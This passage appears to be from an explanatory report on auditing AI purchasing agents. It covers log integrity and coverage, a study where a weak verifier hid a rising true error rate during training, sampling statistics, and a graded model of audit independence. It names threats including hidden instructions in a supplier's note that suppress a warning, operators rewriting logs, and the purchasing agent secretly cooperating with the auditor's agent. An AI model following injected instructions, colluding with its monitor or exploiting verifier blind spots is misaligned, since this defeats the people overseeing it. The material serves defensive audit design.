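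Even this proves only which software ran, not that it behaved well. If the agent read a forged email and treated it as real, the hardware would produce an authentic record of the mistake, and the reviewer would still need to contact the supplier. Ghanem and Al-Bander also warn that better evidence means keeping more durable records, some of them containing personal data. They suggest protecting only the records that an auditor's conclusion depends on, and grading the evidence by the weakest of those.

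According to Ghanem and Al-Bander, the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep automatic logs but doesn't require those logs to be tamper-evident. A company could therefore comply with logs that its own administrators can rewrite.

### Genuine records with parts missing

A record can be genuine but leave out too much. Ghanem and Al-Bander use "integrity" for whether a record is genuine and "coverage" for how much it includes. When the faulty connector from the earlier example drops the second page of an email, a hash can still prove that nobody altered the first page.

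One example comes from Certisyn, a verification company that keeps a register of 3,413 public web addresses. Its software stopped reading at 8,388,608 bytes, and 74 addresses returned exactly that amount. Another 8 went over the limit only after the software decompressed data it had already cut short. Certisyn excluded all 82 because the readings might be incomplete. Hashes of those readings could have been correct, signed and impossible to alter undetected, yet covered only the beginning of each page.

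A higher evidence grade wouldn't have fixed this. Ghanem and Al-Bander instead want each important record to state whether the reading finished, what population it came from, and what the system left out and why. If a record doesn't state these things, an auditor may use it only as evidence about the part the system observed.

Whole decisions can also be missing from the records. The PCAOB's *AS 2315*, its standard on sampling, points out that an auditor can't find omitted items by sampling the recorded ones. If the purchasing agent made payments that never entered its log, checking every entry in the log wouldn't reveal them. The auditor should start with the bank's list of outgoing payments and look for each sampled payment in the log.

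### When the reviewer measures its own success

The easiest single measure of how well a company's reviewer is working is the share of finished decisions that the reviewer considers wrong. But a reviewer that accepted a forgery will usually count the payment as sound. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, completed at the end of August 2026, measured how misleading that share can be.

In the main experiment, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, answered school maths problems. GPT-4o mini judged each answer without seeing the correct one. If it rejected the answer, the system delivered a replacement from a teacher model and later trained the small model on the replacements. The researchers calculated the error rate of the delivered answers twice, once from GPT-4o mini's judgements and once from the answer key.

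The verifier's figure stayed near 3 per cent throughout the extra training, while the true error rate rose from 14 to 32 per cent. Without that training, the true rate stayed near 13 per cent, so the training had made the system much worse. A manager who saw only the verifier's figure would have had no reason to stop the training.

This was a single training run with small, old models, so neither the 32 per cent nor the path towards it is a forecast for a current system. The gap between the two figures is more convincing than the exact numbers, because it existed before training began and has a simple cause.

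A better verifier would narrow the gap, but it can also reject correct answers. On harder maths problems, GPT-4o mini accepted 42 per cent of the small model's wrong answers, while two stronger verifiers accepted between 5 and 9 per cent. One of the two rejected 46 per cent of all answers, although only 39 per cent were wrong. Improving the acting model can make the problem worse. With GPT-4o mini as the verifier, the share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 12 per cent for the smallest model to 55 per cent for one 28 times as large, probably because stronger models make more convincing mistakes.

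The study recommends regularly checking a small sample against known answers. Even a sample of 100 answers would have exposed the problem, because about 14 would have been wrong at the lowest true error rate, while the verifier's figure implied 3.

The purchasing company has no list of which payments should have been approved, so it has to create one by phoning suppliers about a random sample of payments, including ones that both agents approved.

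### What a clean sample can prove

Suppose an auditor picks 299 payments at random from a very large number, investigates each one fully and finds no fault. If the true fault rate were 1 per cent, each payment would have a 99 per cent chance of being sound, and the chance that all 299 were sound would be:

0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0495

A higher fault rate would make a clean sample even less likely. The auditor can therefore report, with 95 per cent confidence, that the fault rate is below 1 per cent. A clean sample of 298 would fall just short of that confidence level. The 95 per cent means that if the true rate were 1 per cent or more, the method would wrongly give this reassurance less than one time in twenty. A single fault among the 299 would raise the upper limit to about 1.6 per cent.

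That may be too little reassurance for a company that makes 10,000 payments a year. One per cent of them is 100 payments, so the auditor's statement would still be true if 20 were fraudulent, as in the earlier example. A random sample of 299 would contain none of those 20 about 54 per cent of the time. At 400,000 pounds each, they would cost the company 8 million pounds.

The smaller sample in the first example, forty changes to suppliers' bank details, proves less. If the auditor finds evidence of a phone call for all forty, the company can be 95 per cent confident only that staff skipped the call in fewer than about 7 per cent of changes. The PCAOB suggests that an auditor who relies heavily on such a sample might tolerate a rate of 5 per cent or less. To support a 5 per cent limit, the auditor would need to check 59 changes and find no missing call. A skipped call isn't necessarily a fraud,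 so the fraud rate would normally be much lower than the rate of skipped calls.

All these figures assume that the tester recognises every fault in the sample. If the tester recognises only half, 299 clean results support a fault rate below 2 per cent, not 1 per cent, and it would take 598 to support the 1 per cent claim. In an earlier example, a reviewer from the agent's own model family caught 5 per cent of the forgeries that the agent had missed. If that reviewer were the tester, 299 clean results would support only a rate below 20 per cent for such forgeries.

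If a tester can't recognise a kind of forgery, no sample is large enough to reveal it. The PCAOB calls this *nonsampling risk*, as distinct from the sampling risk that larger samples reduce, and notes that an auditor can examine every transaction and still miss a fault. A tester can reduce nonsampling risk by phoning the supplier.

The selection must also be random, or at least give every payment a chance of being picked. An auditor who picks the 299 most suspicious payments may catch more frauds, but can't use the result to estimate the fraud rate among the remaining payments.

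### Grading the whole audit

Ghanem and Al-Bander combine the evidence grades with grades for who controls the auditor and how much the auditor's AI system shares with the agent. Each scale runs from 0 to 3.

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What the auditor shares with the agent | What records it uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators | The same model version, tools and hosting | The agent's own account |
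| 1 | Another team under the same management | Tools, filters or hosting, with a different model version | Ordinary logs |
| 2 | An outside organisation that the company pays | At most a cloud service, with a different developer's model | Logs that reveal later tampering |
| 3 | A third party, such as a regulator, that appoints and pays it and gives it enforceable access | No AI component or route to the data, with fixed programs for the main checks | Records made in verified hardware |

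The overall grade is the lowest of the three, because someone who wants an undeserved good result can get it by pressuring the auditor, exploiting a weakness that the auditor's and the agent's models share, or falsifying the records. If a regulator appoints the auditor (3), but the auditor runs the agent's own model (0) and reads the agent's own account (0), the audit gets a 0. If the developers won't disclose which components they use, the second grade can't be higher than 1.

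Ghanem and Al-Bander apply this to a purchasing agent that matches invoices to orders and deliveries and flags anything unusual. In the first configuration, the agent reports on its own work every month, and the grades are 0, 0 and 0. In the second, an internal audit team checks its work using another agent from the same model family, along with ordinary logs, and the grades are 1, 0 and 1. In the third, an outside firm uses another developer's model, a fixed program for matching invoices, and records from verified hardware. The grades are 2, 3 and 3.

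The table gives the modelled chance that each audit finds *and* reports a fault that the purchasing agent missed.

| Fault | Agent reviews itself | Internal audit, same model family | External audit, different components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions in a supplier's note suppress a warning | 0% | 5.9% | 77.3% |
| A duplicate invoice has altered payee details | 0% | 5.9% | 90.0% |
| An operator rewrites the log afterwards | 0% | 0% | 90.0% |
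| The purchasing agent and the auditor's agent secretly cooperate | 0% | 0% | 77.3% |

All these percentages, like the 5.9 per cent described earlier, come from assumed inputs, not measurements. For the outside firm, Ghanem and Al-Bander assumed a 90 per cent chance of reporting a fault once found. They also assumed that common causes account for only 5 per cent of its AI system's misses, which gives a catch rate of 85.9 per cent:

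0.90 × 0.859 ≈ 0.773

If the fixed program did not help with hidden instructions or secret cooperation, the 77.3 per cent would fall to 45.8 per cent. The 5.9 per cent for internal audit is also calculated only for a second agent whose findings people report, so it leaves out anything the human auditors would find themselves, such as a missing phone call.

The internal audit's two zeros come from a different assumption, that ordinary logs contain no usable trace of those faults. In the model, even an auditor appointed by a regulator and using entirely different components scores zero if it has only ordinary logs. This is the clearest case of one weak condition limiting the rest. For an audit whose three grades are all 1, raising either of the first two to 3 leaves the model's worst result unchanged, while raising the evidence grade to 3 improves it by 17.4 percentage points.

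The model also suggests that hiring an outsider isn't always the best use of money. An external firm that uses the agent's model family and logs that reveal tampering has a worst result of 8.9 per cent, while an internal team with different components and records from verified hardware reaches 51.6 per cent. That ranking depends on the assumed inputs too, particularly the generous 60 per cent chance that an internal team reports what it finds. A team whose managers suppressed most of its findings would do far worse.

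### Objections to using the lowest grade

A check can't stop a larger share of faults than the smallest factor in the chain from reach to effect. But Ghanem and Al-Bander's grades are labels rather than probabilities, and they acknowledge several problems with taking the lowest label.

A 2 for control of the auditor may not represent the same strength as a 2 for evidence. Splitting one level of a scale into two would change some audits' overall grades even though the audits themselves were the same. The lowest grade can also point to the wrong weakness. An audit with grades of 1, 2 and 3 seems weakest in who controls the auditor. But its assumed chance of reporting a fault is 60 per cent, and its chance of catching one is only 50.9 per cent.

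The rule also ranks some audits in the wrong order. The internal team with a worst result of 51.6 per cent gets an overall grade of 1, while an audit with three 2s gets a higher grade but reaches only 45.8 per cent. This happens because strong components and records can more than make up for a weaker reporting line.

Ghanem and Al-Bander compared the lowest-grade rule with alternatives across all 64 possible combinations of grades. Multiplying the three grades predicted the modelled results slightly better than taking the lowest. Averaging them overstated the worst result in 92.2 per cent of combinations, compared with 26.6 per cent for the lowest grade. Multiplication overstated it in 15.6 per cent, but understated it more often. These comparisons all use the same assumed inputs, so they test whether the rule fits the model, not whether it fits real audits.

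Ghanem and Al-Bander keep the lowest grade as the overall grade because it is easy to read and identifies the lowest-graded part of the audit, but they want auditors to publish all three grades with every opinion. An audit graded 1, 3, 3 and another graded 3, 3, 1 both have an overall grade of 1. If all three grades are published, a buyer can see that the first audit needs a more independent auditor and the second needs logs that nobody can secretly rewrite.
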